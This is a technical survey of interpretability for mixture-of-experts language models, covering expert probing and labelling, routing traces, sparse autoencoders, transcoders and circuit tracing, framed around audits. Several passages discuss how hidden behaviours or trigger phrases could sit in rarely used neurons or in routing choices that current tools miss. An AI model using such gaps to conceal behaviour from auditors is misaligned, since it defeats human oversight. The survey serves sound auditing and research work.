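| Model | Share of experts used | Components to choose from | Tokens per component |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B (dense) | – | 32 layers | 5,000 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25% | 256 experts | 1,250 |
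| gpt-oss-20b | 12.5% | 768 experts | 625 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 12.5% | 1,024 experts | 625 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.3% | 6,144 experts | 313 |

Suppose every probe had a true accuracy of 80%. An average OLMoE expert has about 156 test tokens, so the standard error would be about three percentage points, and the best of 1,024 independent probes would score about 90% by luck. The best of 32 probes with 1,250 test tokens each would score about 82%. In these models, sparser routing comes with more probes to choose from, so luck could produce some of the sparsity trend.

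The router's filtering causes a more serious problem. The 5,000 tokens are half positive and half negative, but the ones routed to a given expert may not be. The team scored its probes with F1, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of true cases found). If 90% of the tokens that reach an expert are LaTeX, a probe that always answers "yes" gets an F1 of 0.95 without using any neuron. In a dense model, which processes all the balanced tokens, the same probe gets 0.67. Choosing the best expert for each concept therefore favours experts whose tokens the router has already sorted by concept. The scores of such experts would barely improve between k = 1 and k = 64.

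The paper describes no control for the number of candidates or for class balance after routing, in either the main text or the appendices. Lasy and colleagues criticise other parts of the work but don't raise these two points, so both are this report's argument and not a published finding. Herbst and colleagues filtered the tokens deliberately, to measure what an expert represents on the inputs it actually gets. On that reading, their result shows that a router and an expert together isolate many concepts, but it is weaker evidence that the neurons themselves are cleaner.

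The objection would be easy to test. The team could rebalance each expert's tokens after routing, then choose the best expert on one set of texts and score it on another. It could also probe OLMo-7B on only the tokens that a given OLMoE expert receives, which would give the dense model the same benefit from routing.

There is a theoretical reason to expect cleaner experts. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, trained tiny networks to compress a list of artificial features, most of them zero on any given input, and then to reconstruct it. They measured the interference on feature i as

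Σ (ŵ_i · w_j)², summed over the other features j

where w_j is the direction that stores feature j and ŵ_i is the direction of feature i scaled to length one. In a dense network, any feature can interfere with any other. In an MoE network, features that the router sends to different experts can't interfere, so there is less pressure to crowd them together.

With 100 features and 20 hidden dimensions in total, networks of 4, 10 and 20 experts stored fewer features per dimension than a dense network, and they stored fewer still as the number of experts grew. The dense network still reconstructed its input best. All three MoE networks used 20% to 25% of their experts on each input, so this experiment shows the effect of using more and smaller experts, not of sparser routing. The evidence on routing sparsity comes from even smaller networks, with two or three features and one active expert.

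Chaudhari and colleagues also use "monosemantic" for features that overlap little, even if no single neuron corresponds to any of them. Their result can therefore hold in a model whose individual neurons are hard to interpret. They are unsure whether it transfers to real language models.

### A recipe for labelling an expert

If an expert's neurons are fairly clean and the router sends it related tokens, the whole expert might do one job that a sentence can describe. Herbst and colleagues tried this with a language model as the labeller. The method needs no SAE. A team that has saved routing weights and the vectors entering an MoE layer can follow it:

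1. Run about two million tokens of varied text through the model, with one random 32-token sequence from each document.
2. For every token that reaches expert i, compute g_i‖E_i(x)‖, the routing weight multiplied by the length of the expert's output vector. Score each sequence by its highest token and keep the top 40.
3. Show 20 of these sequences to an explainer model. Mark the tokens that the expert processed and, for the highest-scoring ones, list the three words that the expert's output promotes most according to the logit lens.
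4. Ask the explainer for a single hypothesis of 3 to 12 words about what the expert does.
5. Give a scorer model the hypothesis and 20 new sequences, ten from this expert and ten from others in the same layer. Compute the F1 of its yes-or-no answers.
6. Have a model write 20 test sentences from the label alone. Each needs a trigger word, on which the expert should run, and a target word, which it should promote. Run the sentences and rank the layer's experts by how much each adds directly to the target word's score.

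The product in step 2 measures how far the expert moves the residual stream. An expert with a weight of 0.5 and an output of length 0.2 moves it by 0.1, while one with a weight of 0.1 and an output of length 4 moves it by 0.4. Ranking by weight alone would put the first expert higher, even though it moves the stream less. Including the output's length may matter less in practice than in theory. When Lasy and colleagues labelled experts in gpt-oss-20b, ranking sequences by the router's scores alone gave slightly better labels than this procedure did.

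Herbst and colleagues labelled the experts in eight layers of OLMoE and in three layers each of Qwen3-30B-A3B and Baidu's ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, roughly a thousand experts in all. They used Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview both to write the labels and to score them. Most labels scored above 0.8.

Expert 17 in OLMoE's last layer is an example of a well-labelled expert. Its top sequences contain a lot of LaTeX, and its output is largest on single-letter symbols such as C, k and H inside nested formulas. It mostly promotes closing braces. The explainer described it as closing LaTeX mathematical environments by predicting closing braces and formatting markers, and the scorer then classified all 20 held-out sequences correctly.

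Counting routed tokens would not have revealed this. The team sorted the vocabulary into clusters of related tokens, then measured how much the mix of tokens reaching an expert differs from the average for its layer, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). It did the same for the words that the expert's output promotes. With 5,000 clusters, expert 17 scored 0.065 for the tokens it receives and 0.349 for the words it promotes. For comparison, with only two equally common clusters, an expert that took 90% of its tokens from one of them would score about 0.15. Expert 17 therefore looks like a generalist when judged by its inputs. With only ten broad clusters, even its output score is unremarkable, at 0.049.

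The same pattern appears across OLMoE's late layers, where experts' outputs are much more distinctive at 5,000 clusters than at ten. Herbst and colleagues take this as evidence that experts perform narrow tasks rather than covering whole domains. Their examples include an expert that completes chemical suffixes and one that supplies role-playing game vocabulary.

A label can score highly and still be wrong. Expert 60 in layer 9 of OLMoE was labelled "Proper names and locations from non-Western cultures, especially Asian and African", with an F1 of 0.88. The team later found that the expert responds to letter combinations such as "iy" and "uru", which are common in such names but also occur elsewhere, as "uru" does in "GuruFocus", a financial website. An auditor looking for nationality bias might have cited that label as evidence. The ten positive examples in the scoring test come from the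 same top 40 sequences as the explainer's examples, so they tend to share whatever coincidence led to the wrong label.

Labels can also be too narrow. The explainer labelled expert 10 in OLMoE's last layer as predicting verbs of achievement and overcoming, because its examples included "defeat" and "prevail". But most of the expert's sequences involved ordinary verbs such as "pull" and "call". The scorer rejected those sequences, so recall was 0.1 and F1 was 0.18.

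Herbst and colleagues applied the trigger and target test to 30 OLMoE experts, ten from each of three layers. In the phrase "the elephant in the room", for example, the last "the" is the trigger and "room" is the target. On most sentences written for a given expert, that expert ranked in the top eight of the 64 in its layer. In 80% of cases where a sentence was written for a different expert, the router did not select it.

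Those figures need baselines. OLMoE runs eight experts per token, so any expert that runs and doesn't lower the target word's score will normally rank in the top eight. An average expert is also idle on 87.5% of tokens, so being idle on 80% of the control sentences is no better than chance. More usefully, the router consistently chose the labelled expert on that expert's own sentences, and the expert often ranked first. The ranking measures an expert's direct contribution to a word, not what the model would have written without that expert, and the team recommends treating labels as tentative until they have been tested by switching experts off.

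### One job or many

Lasy and colleagues think a single label for an expert is usually wrong. Text contains far more fine-grained subjects and constructions than a layer has experts, so each expert has to handle many of them. An expert could handle related ones, such as anatomy, diseases and surgery, and then a label like "medicine" would fit. Or it could handle unrelated ones, which Lasy and colleagues call superposed specialisation. One expert they describe responds both to C preprocessor directives and to herbs and spices.

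They offer two reasons why training might favour collections of unrelated subjects. Subjects that rarely appear together can share an expert with little interference, just as features can share neurons. And if load is balanced over small batches, a batch with only one or two subjects still has to use all the experts, so the router must split each subject up. The second reason is weaker for OLMoE, which trained on batches of four million tokens, enough to hold thousands of documents on different subjects.

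To find out what an expert serves, they turn to SAE features. The router selects an expert in gpt-oss-20b if its score is higher than the fourth-highest score among the other experts, and the difference between the two is the expert's margin. Suppose an expert scores 1.4 and the threshold is 1.1, so that its margin is 0.3. If one SAE feature contributes 0.5 to that margin, removing the feature would lower it to about −0.2, and the router would choose another expert. Lasy and colleagues estimate these contributions with gradients:

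c_if = z_f · (d_f · ∇m_i)

Here z_f is the activation of feature f, d_f is its direction and ∇m_i is the gradient of the margin of expert i. For each expert, the method keeps the 45 features whose contributions are most specific to tokens that reach it. The explainer then receives two groups of texts for each feature. The feature is active in both groups, but the router chose the expert only in the first. From these texts the explainer writes one description, which may list several unrelated uses.

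Their scoring test is harder than the one Herbst and colleagues use. It has 15 texts in which the expert runs and 85 in which it never does, and the positive texts can contain any token routed to the expert, not just the tokens for which its output is largest.

| Method | F1 on gpt-oss-20b | F1 on OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "yes" | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| List of each expert's 100 commonest tokens | 0.299 | 0.342 |
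| Labels by the method of Herbst and colleagues | 0.383 | 0.305 |
| Descriptions from SAE features | 0.492 | 0.602 |

The gain that *RouterInterp* reports depends on the version of the paper and on the baseline. The ICML 2026 abstract reports a gain of 57% for gpt-oss-20b over methods based on token statistics, an earlier ICLR abstract reports 77% over "prior methods", and the October 2026 version reports about 65%. The last figure compares a score of 0.492 with the simple token list's 0.299, which is barely better than always answering "yes". The gain is 28% over the labels of Herbst and colleagues, and 18% over the best of the paper's own methods without SAE features.

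The descriptions are also much too unreliable to predict individual routing decisions. On gpt-oss-20b, with the sparser of the two SAE sets, fewer than half of the scorer's "yes" answers were right, and it missed about a third of the true cases. The descriptions depend on good SAEs, and SAE quality varies by layer.

Much of the gap between the two teams' scores comes from how they tested. For example, a label might let the scorer recognise 80% of an expert's texts and wrongly accept 20% of the others. Its F1 would be 0.80 on a test with ten texts of each kind, but the same label would get 0.55 on a test with 15 of the expert's texts and 85 others.

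The labels also depend on how each team chose its texts. Two million tokens make 62,500 sequences, and an average OLMoE expert runs at least once in almost all of them. Herbst and colleagues used only the 40 sequences with the largest outputs, fewer than one in a thousand. Their labels therefore describe what an expert does when it contributes most, while Lasy and colleagues try to describe everything the router sends to it. An expert could have one prominent function and dozens of minor ones, in which case both teams would have described it correctly.

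They do disagree about whether the expert is a coherent unit. Lasy and colleagues took the 20 features that best predict each expert and grouped all the features into about 50 clusters by the meaning of their descriptions. If an expert covered one domain, its features would fall into one cluster. In the deepest layer tested, each expert's 20 features fell into an average of 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, compared with about 16.6 under random assignment. Experts are therefore much more mixed than a single domain, but considerably more ordered than chance, about a third of the way from random assignment to a single cluster.

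This test groups features by subject, whereas Herbst and colleagues claim that experts specialise by task. A feature for matrix notation and one for file paths might fall into different clusters even if one expert responds to both by predicting a closing bracket. Lasy and colleagues acknowledge that experts may group inputs that need similar processing, and leave the question open.

An experiment on OLMoE could distinguish between the accounts, since both teams have labelled its experts. It would sort each expert's tokens into ten equal groups by g_i‖E_i(x)‖ and score the short labels on each group. If a label holds only in the top group, it describes a small part of what the expert does. The experiment would then compare the expert's output vectors across the unrelated subjects it handles. Similar outputs would support the view that the expert performs a common task across those subjects,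 while unrelated outputs would mean that it performs several functions. Neither team has published this comparison.

The disagreement does not affect the earlier claim about neurons. Each of the 1,024 neurons in an OLMoE expert could respond to one concept while the expert as a whole handles many.

### Word senses and reasoning in DeepSeek-R1

Both teams labelled experts only in models with at most about 30 billion parameters. In *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale*, Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025) studied the much larger DeepSeek-R1 with a test that controls for the word itself. They took about 1,000 pairs of sentences, where both sentences in a pair contain the same word, such as "bank", in either the same sense or two different ones. They asked the model to define the word in each sentence and counted the experts used in both runs.

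Because models differ in how many experts they run, the team rescaled the count:

score = (observed overlap − expected overlap) / (maximum overlap − expected overlap)

Two random sets of eight experts from DeepSeek-R1's 256 share 0.25 experts on average. If two runs share five, the score is (5 − 0.25) / (8 − 0.25), or about 0.61.

Pairs with the same sense shared more experts than pairs with different senses, so routing depends on more than the spelling of a word. The difference was largest in the middle layers. It was statistically significant in all three models tested, including two versions of Mixtral, and grew with model size. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain why. DeepSeek-R1 is larger than Mixtral, but it also has 32 times as many experts per layer and was trained differently, so the title's claim about scale is stronger than the experiment supports.

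The evidence is weaker for their second claim, that some experts specialise in kinds of reasoning. They recorded DeepSeek-R1's activations in one layer while it tried to activate a reactor in a simulated laboratory, and trained an SAE on them. One feature was active on "Wait", "bet" and "probably", which suggests that it represents doubt about a plan. Experts 133 and 136 were among the five most frequently selected for eight of the ten tokens the paper lists for this feature.

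But the paper gives no baseline for how often these experts ran on the rest of the text. Three of the other recurring experts, 81, 89 and 138, are also the ones most associated with "reactor" and "microscope", so they may just be active whenever the model writes about this laboratory. The team did not switch any of them off to see whether the reasoning changed.

### How much of an expert a token uses

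Even a correct label describes an expert as a whole, and a token may need only a small part of that expert. In *Uncovering Intra-expert Activation Sparsity for Efficient Mixture-of-Expert Model Execution*, Park, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured this while looking for ways to make models faster. For each token, they ranked the neurons of the selected experts by activation and set the lowest to zero. They increased the proportion of zeroed neurons until the model's average score on five multiple-choice benchmarks fell to 95% of its original value.

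The smallest of the eight models, with one billion parameters, tolerated zeroing 26.5% of neurons. Llama 4 Maverick, with 400 billion, tolerated 90.8%, the source of the often-repeated 90% figure. Besides being larger, Maverick runs a single routed expert per token, with 8,192 neurons, while the smallest model's experts have 512 each.

This result is consistent with one expert doing several unrelated jobs, since it could use a different small group of neurons for each. But Park and colleagues measured how many neurons a token needs and did not test whether different subjects need different neurons. In the one expert they examined in detail, a few neurons were active far more often than the rest, and more than half were never among the 5% they kept. Testing the idea would require comparing which neurons are active when the same expert processes, say, C code and recipes.

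Even with a benchmark score of 95%, the remaining neurons may do something of interest. Multiple-choice questions seldom trigger unusual behaviour, and a hidden behaviour that appears on one prompt in 10,000 could depend entirely on neurons discarded on the basis of this test. An auditor should not drop these neurons to save storage.

### Using a routing trace in an audit

A routing trace records exactly which routed experts ran and takes up little space. It is best suited to comparisons. If an auditor suspects that a model behaves differently when a prompt mentions a certain company, they can run several hundred pairs of prompts that differ only in the company's name, and compare how often each expert runs on the words that follow it. Keeping those words the same in both versions matters because different words go to different experts anyway. Olson and colleagues held the word constant in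 their test for the same reason.

Testing thousands of experts makes false alarms likely. DeepSeek-V3 has 14,848 routed experts across its 58 MoE layers, so a test at the usual 5% level would flag about 742 of them even if the company's name had no effect. Counting each token as a separate observation would produce more false alarms, because tokens from the same text aren't independent. Retesting the flagged experts on a second set of prompts can show which effects are real.

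Routing decisions and labels can help an auditor choose which experts to examine. An expert that runs more often after the company's name may be responding to the name's spelling, to business writing or to something the developers would prefer to hide. To find out what the expert adds, the auditor has to read its output or switch it off.

Finding no difference in routing is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same experts could run in both cases with different neurons active. The behaviour could also arise in attention or in a shared expert, which a trace of routed experts doesn't cover. Ying, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, looked for the neurons that contribute most to a model's answers and counted which experts contained them. In the models with shared experts that they compared on the MMLU knowledge test, the ten experts that contributed most often were all shared.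 Shared experts have more opportunities to contribute because they run on every token, but a trace that omits them can still miss some of the most consistently important components.

Combinations of experts may carry more information than single experts. A layer of gpt-oss-20b can choose its four experts in 35,960 ways, and Lasy and colleagues suggest that such combinations, or a token's path through successive layers, may be easier to interpret. Auditors need much more text to study them, because most combinations will be rare. Small numerical differences can also change which experts run, so a path recorded on one server may not recur exactly on another.

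A trace supports one firm conclusion about cause. If an expert ran on none of the tokens in a prompt and answer, its weights had no effect on that answer. Every token matters because attention carries the effects of earlier tokens forward. Each token uses only about 3% of DeepSeek-V3's routed experts, but if tokens chose their experts independently and evenly, a 200-token text would use 99.8% of them. Although real routing is more concentrated, a long conversation will still leave few experts to rule out.

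## Training sparse autoencoders and tracing circuits

Expert labels are coarse and routing traces are incomplete, so researchers who want finer units of analysis usually train a sparse autoencoder (SAE). In an MoE model, they can train it on the residual stream, the summed output of an MoE layer, or the activations inside each expert.

### Where to train an SAE

Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the residual stream works the same way as in a dense model. Every token supplies one training vector, regardless of which experts ran. The features describe what the model has computed by that layer, but the SAE doesn't show which expert or attention block produced them.

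An SAE on the MoE layer's output covers only what that layer adds, and it also gets an example from every token. It might seem to lose the experts, since the layer has already added their outputs together. But the encoder is linear up to its last step, so the score of a feature with encoder direction w splits exactly into one term per expert:

w · y = w · S(x) + Σ g_i (w · E_i(x))

In the invented layer from the test of hooks, expert 3 contributes (1.5, −0.75), expert 7 contributes (0, 1) and the shared expert contributes (0.5, 0.5). A feature with encoder direction (0.6, 0.8) gets 0.3 from expert 3, 0.8 from expert 7 and 0.7 from the shared expert. Expert 7 contributes most, although its router weight is a third of expert 3's. On a real model, a researcher needs the separate expert outputs only for the tokens of interest.

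This approach handles rarely used experts poorly. Training minimises the average error over all tokens, and an expert that runs on one token in 300 hardly affects that average, so the concepts it handles may get no features of their own.

Training a separate SAE for each expert avoids this competition but leaves each SAE with less data. DeepSeek-V3 activates eight of 256 routed experts per token, so with even routing each expert processes about 3% of the tokens, or about 94 million out of three billion. Goodfire estimates that tens of millions of tokens are enough for a useful SAE on a smaller model, while a model the size of Kimi K2 needs billions. It isn't clear which estimate applies to one expert of a very large model, but the lower one seems more likely because each routed expert in DeepSeek-V3 has only 2,048 neurons. In that case, 94 million tokens would be plenty.

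An expert that runs a tenth as often gets 9.4 million tokens, which is probably too few. Raising that to 94 million would mean running 30 billion tokens through the model, which would take about $26,000 of GPU time at the speed and prices of Goodfire's Kimi run. It's cheaper to use the routing trace to see what kind of text reaches the expert and collect more of it, though the SAE then learns from an unrepresentative sample.

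The number of SAEs is a problem too. An SAE with 16,384 features, trained on the 7,168-number output of one DeepSeek-V3 expert, has 235 million parameters. Training one for each of a layer's 256 experts takes 60 billion, about five times as many as the experts themselves have. Training on each expert's 2,048 neurons instead reduces the total to 17 billion and discards no information, because the expert's output is a fixed linear function of its neurons. However, if several experts respond to the same concept, each expert's SAE learns its own copy of the feature, and researchers have to match the copies. Per-expert SAEs can also miss a direction that appears only when the model adds several experts' outputs.

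An SAE on the summed output is therefore the better first choice for most questions about which expert contributed what. Training one inside an expert makes sense when other evidence already points to that expert.

Some SAEs contain their own experts, which don't correspond to experts in any language model. These SAEs send each activation vector through only part of a large dictionary to save computation, and the language model they describe can be dense. In *Beyond Redundancy*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) built one with 24,576 features for GPT-2, an old dense model. Its reconstruction error was 37% to 43% lower than that of the next-best SAE when 32 to 128 features were active. But the team matched the SAEs by computation, so the ordinary ones had only 768 features, equal to the number of dimensions in GPT-2's activations.

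### The SAEs released so far

| SAEs | Layers | Features per SAE | Training text | Published quality measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire, DeepSeek-R1 (two SAEs) | not given | not given | a reasoning dataset; OpenR1-Math | none in the announcement |
| Goodfire, Kimi K2 Thinking | one, number not given | not given | 3 billion tokens | none in the announcement |
| Arditi, gpt-oss-20b | 11 on Neuronpedia | about 131,000 | not given on Neuronpedia | none on Neuronpedia |
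| Qwen-Scope, Qwen3-30B-A3B | all 48 | about 32,000 or 128,000 | Qwen's pretraining data | few dead features |
| Qwen-Scope, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | all 40 | about 32,000 or 128,000 | Qwen's pretraining data | few dead features |

All of these read the residual stream except perhaps the R1 SAEs, for which Goodfire doesn't say where in the model it took the activations. One of the example features for R1 is numbered 24,186, so that dictionary must have at least about 24,000 features, more than three times the width of R1's residual stream.

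Arditi's SAEs use BatchTopK, which keeps the strongest feature activations across a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens get more active features than others. According to Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*, the site shows example texts from chats and ordinary documents, along with automatically written labels. Lasy and colleagues used SAE features from gpt-oss-20b to describe its experts, which is some evidence that the features are useful but doesn't measure how much of the residual stream they capture.

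In its account of training, *Qwen-Scope* gives only one measure of SAE quality, the number of dead features, which are features that never activate. It describes adding a small penalty to keep features in use and reports that almost all of the SAEs had a negligible number of dead features. An SAE with few dead features uses most of its dictionary but can still reconstruct activations badly.

The Qwen team also discarded activation vectors of extreme length, which came mostly from two dense models and often from the first token of a text. Goodfire found unusually strong activations in R1 near the end of its opening restatement of the user's question, so a filter that drops only first tokens would miss them. Goodfire also found that the active features differed strongly between the prompt, the reasoning and the answer. An SAE trained mainly on reasoning may therefore do worse on the prompt,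 where an auditor would look for a trigger.

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares five open SAE collections. Only Qwen-Scope covers MoE models, and its SAEs are limited to the residual stream. The other four include SAEs on the output of the feed-forward block. Anyone who wants a feed-forward SAE for an MoE layer will probably have to train it.

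Users should measure the quality of the existing SAEs before relying on them. The usual measure is the fraction of variance unexplained, the squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations. A second test replaces the activation x with its reconstruction x̂, runs the rest of the model and measures how much the predictions change. On an MoE model, it's also worth counting how many later expert choices stay the same, because reconstruction error can change the routing just as steering can.

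### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE lists the features at one point in the model. Circuit tracing, which researchers at Anthropic introduced, tries to show how features in one layer produce features in later ones. It relies on transcoders. A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but a researcher trains it to predict the feed-forward block's output from the block's input, so that it can replace the block:

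f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)  and  W_dec f + b_dec ≈ FFN(x)

With a transcoder in every layer, the influence of feature s on a later feature t is

A(s→t) = a_s · (e_t · J d_s)

where a_s is the activation of feature s, d_s is the direction it writes to the residual stream and e_t is the direction that feature t reads. The matrix J describes how a change in the residual stream at the first feature's layer carries through to the second's. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies this method to a dense four-billion-parameter Gemma model. It computes these values for all pairs of active features and drops the weak ones. What remains is an attribution graph, which leads from the prompt through a manageable number of features to the predicted word.

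J is easy to compute because the method keeps attention patterns fixed at their values from the original run. These patterns determine how much each token draws on every other token. The graph shows what information passed between tokens but not why the model attended to those tokens.

In an MoE layer, the router's choice of experts is another thing a researcher could freeze when tracing a circuit. A transcoder that replaces the whole layer has no router, so it has to imitate the switching between experts as well as their computations. If the graph uses the experts' own neurons instead, the router stays, and the researcher has to decide how to treat it.

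### Why gradients miss expert switches

Suppose a layer runs one expert per token. Expert A has a router score of 1.00 and adds 3 to the score of the answer "yes". Expert B has a router score of 0.98 and would subtract 1. An edit in an earlier layer raises B's router score by 0.03, so the layer runs B instead of A and the score of "yes" falls by 4. The gradient predicts no change, because the selected expert has a weight of one and a tiny change in the router scores doesn't alter the selection.

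The jump is usually smaller when several experts run. In a router like Mixtral's, the expert that drops out and the one that replaces it have equal scores when they switch, so the layer's output changes by g(E_j(x) − E_i(x)), where g is the routing weight that either expert would get at that point. This weight is often low because the switch involves the lowest-ranked of the selected experts. But each switch changes the input to later routers and can cause more switches.

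*Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (Boix-Adsera, 2025) describes the same structure geometrically. A router divides the layer's possible inputs into regions, one for each set of active experts. Inside a region, the layer behaves like a single small feed-forward network and gradients work as usual, but they don't show what happens when an input crosses into another region.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, measured how much this matters in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma 4 26B-A4B. At the last token of a multiple-choice question, they replaced one active expert with an inactive one in each of up to three layers. They recorded how the edit changed the gap between the scores of the reference answer and the highest-scoring alternative, and checked how well various methods had predicted that change.

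The strongest derivative-based method sampled first and second derivatives at five points between the original expert's output and the replacement's. On 24 questions, with two or three experts replaced at once, its average error was 0.055 on Qwen and 0.122 on Gemma, in the units of the model's scores. When the team repeated the edits but forced later layers to keep their original experts, the errors fell to 0.0002 and 0.0014. Using twenty points instead of five barely reduced the error when later layers could switch experts, so almost all of the error came from those switches.

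### Fixing the routing or modelling it

Those results make a fair case for fixing the routing, as circuit tracing already does with attention patterns. With later experts fixed, the average size of an edit's effect was still 91% of its natural value on Qwen and 93% on Gemma, and derivatives predicted it almost perfectly. But averages can hide large differences between individual edits. When Xu and colleagues used the five-point method to pick the five most influential of 32 edits, its picks included 63% of the actual top five on Qwen and 78% on Gemma.

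Their alternative is to model the router:

1. Run the unedited model and save the router scores and expert outputs, including the outputs of some experts that the router didn't select.
2. Use derivatives to estimate how the edit changes the scores in the next router.
3. Apply the router's real selection rule to those scores. If an expert changes, use the saved outputs to estimate the effect on later routers and on the answer.
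4. Repeat the estimate with later expert choices fixed, and subtract the second result from the first. The difference is the estimated effect of switching.
5. Add this difference to an ordinary second-order prediction.

On 158 questions from three benchmarks, this method reduced the average error by 60% to 63% on Qwen and by 22% to 47% on Gemma, compared with the five-point method. It also found 79% of the five most influential edits on Qwen and 83% on Gemma. The calculation currently takes more compute than making the edits and running the model, so for now an auditor with a short list of edits is better off testing them directly. The method's gains were also smaller in earlier measurements at 16-bit precision, which most people use.

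Fixing the routing has another drawback for audits. If a trigger phrase works by sending later tokens to an expert that produces unwanted behaviour, a graph with fixed routing can show what the expert did, but not how the phrase affected the choice of expert.

A researcher could add that step by treating the router's choice as another target in the graph. If expert i was narrowly selected and expert j narrowly missed, the difference between their scores, ignoring any selection-bias term, is (r_i − r_j) · x, where r_i and r_j are their rows in the router matrix and x is the router's input vector. The direction r_i − r_j can replace e_t in the influence formula, so the graph would show which earlier features favoured i over j. Lasy and colleagues do something similar when they measure how SAE features affect an expert's margin, though they don't build a full circuit.

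### Circuits across experts

Few researchers have published circuits for MoE models. A search of arXiv for papers since January 2025 found only one that traces circuits across experts, Shabalin and Piotrowski's *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026). They mainly question whether circuit tracing needs transcoders, and they trace the MoE circuits in an appendix.

Shabalin and Piotrowski start their argument with dense models. In 13 public transcoders, they found many features that closely match a single neuron in both what they read and what they write. In the later layers of most of these models, such features make up roughly a third to over half of the active ones. The other features vary more between training runs. They also tried keeping only a layer's most active neurons and applying a small trained correction. This reconstructed the layer's output less accurately than a transcoder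 did, but kept the model's predictions closer to the original. Much of what transcoders learn may therefore improve reconstruction without affecting the model's predictions.

The argument is stronger for MoE models, which have far more neurons. One layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 131,584, counting its shared expert. A typical transcoder for a model of that size has 262,144 features, or about two per neuron. Since each neuron can write in a positive or a negative direction, a perfect transcoder with that many features might just copy every neuron twice, once for each direction.

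Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders on layer 26 of this model to see whether that happens. Only 15.8% of the features matched neurons, and those features covered 25.6% of the layer's neurons. Starting training from the neurons' weights raised the figures to 30.7% and 44.0%. They conclude that a transcoder is unlikely to help unless it has far more features than the layer has neurons. That would take a lot of compute for DeepSeek-V3, where a layer has about 526,000 neurons and two features per neuron would mean over a million features.

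Neurons are not a complete substitute for transcoders, however. The pair tested 1,500 two-word phrases by finding the best neuron or feature for each and checking whether the text that activated it most contained the phrase. Transcoder features passed for 76% of phrases, neurons in the MoE model Gemma 4 26B-A4B for 20%, and neurons in dense models for almost none.

They then built attribution graphs from Gemma 4's neurons for 23 short prompts and added up each expert's influence. Influence was concentrated in a few experts. The Gini index, which is 0 when all experts have equal influence and approaches 1 when a single expert has all of it, averaged 0.92 within a layer. Dividing each neuron's influence evenly among the eight experts active on its token would have given 0.62. The top two routed experts had more than half of all routed experts' influence. If this holds for other models, an auditor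 tracing one answer may need to examine only one or two routed experts per layer.

But the shared expert outweighed all the routed experts combined in most layers, and the graphs contained no routed neurons in the last five layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski aren't sure whether routed experts matter less there or whether the method underestimates them. In what they call a preliminary investigation, they also inspected a handful of graphs from two Qwen models by hand and often found one dominant expert per layer, with neurons on a similar theme.

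### Models designed to be readable without an SAE

Some researchers instead train models whose own parts are easy to interpret. MoE layers suit this approach because they resemble a very wide feed-forward network in which most neurons are inactive. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) introduces MoE-X, which makes this resemblance closer. Its experts use ReLU, which sets many neurons to exactly zero, and its router favours the experts with the fewest estimated active neurons. The router makes this estimate from the average and spread of each expert's weights, without running every expert.

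The team first trained small models on written records of chess games, where neurons can be checked against the actual position on the board. It scored how well single neurons identify facts about the position (coverage) and how well the neurons together recover it (reconstruction). A dense model scored 0.356 on coverage and 0.608 on reconstruction, an ordinary MoE model 0.424 and 0.734, and MoE-X 0.428 and 0.840. The ordinary MoE design therefore accounts for almost all of the gain in coverage. ReLU experts with an ordinary router scored 0.829 on reconstruction, so most of the further gain there comes from ReLU and very little from the special router.

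The language models had eight experts per layer, two of them active, and either 180 million or 555 million active parameters. On web text, the smaller MoE-X had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 19.4, against 18.4 for an ordinary MoE model and 22.8 for a dense GPT-2. GPT-2 has only 124 million parameters, so the comparison with it favours MoE-X. The larger MoE-X did slightly better than the ordinary MoE model on two of four test sets and slightly worse on the other two. To measure interpretability, a language model was given a short description of a neuron or feature and used to predict which texts would activate it. The predictions were about as accurate for the smaller MoE-X as for GPT-2's SAE features, and more accurate for the larger MoE-X.

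*Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) introduces MoWE, an MoE layer in which each expert reads the whole input but writes only to its own coordinates of the output. In a normal MoE layer, every selected expert can add to every coordinate. The paper's language models have 768 experts per layer, one for each coordinate of the residual stream, and the router selects 38 for each token. Each expert has eight neurons and produces a single number.

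Boix-Adsera's theory gives some reason to expect tiny experts can work. He proves that if a layer's inputs are always combinations of a few nearly perpendicular directions, an MoE layer with one single-neuron expert per direction can closely approximate any linear function of those inputs. SAEs rest on a similar assumption about activations.

Mankash and colleagues trained 19-layer models on ten billion tokens, using about the same computation per token for each design. To measure readability, they had a language model describe each output coordinate from passages where it was strongly active. The score is higher when a coordinate's description fits new passages for that coordinate better than other coordinates' descriptions do.

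| Model | Total parameters | Prediction loss | Score of the model's coordinates | Score of an SAE's features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 103.5M | 2.452 | 0.375 | 0.489 |
| MoWE | 274.2M | 2.417 | 0.523 | 0.556 |
| Standard MoE | 363.7M | 2.22 | 0.268 | – |

MoWE's coordinates are about as readable as the features of an SAE trained on the dense model. The standard MoE model has the least readable coordinates of the three models. Many experts write to each of its output coordinates, so the coordinates can be hard to read even if neurons inside experts are cleaner than those in dense models, as Herbst and colleagues found.

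The team also used the coordinates to change the model's output. The model normally predicts "degrees" after "A right angle is 90" and "sides" after "A rectangle has four". When the team copied the values of seven coordinates from the first prompt into the second, the model predicted "degrees" for the second as well. In another test, a detector read 15 coordinates to flag hazardous requests, and the team added a fixed pattern to seven coordinates whenever it flagged one. The model then began a refusal on 99 of 100 hazardous requests and nine of 100 harmless ones.

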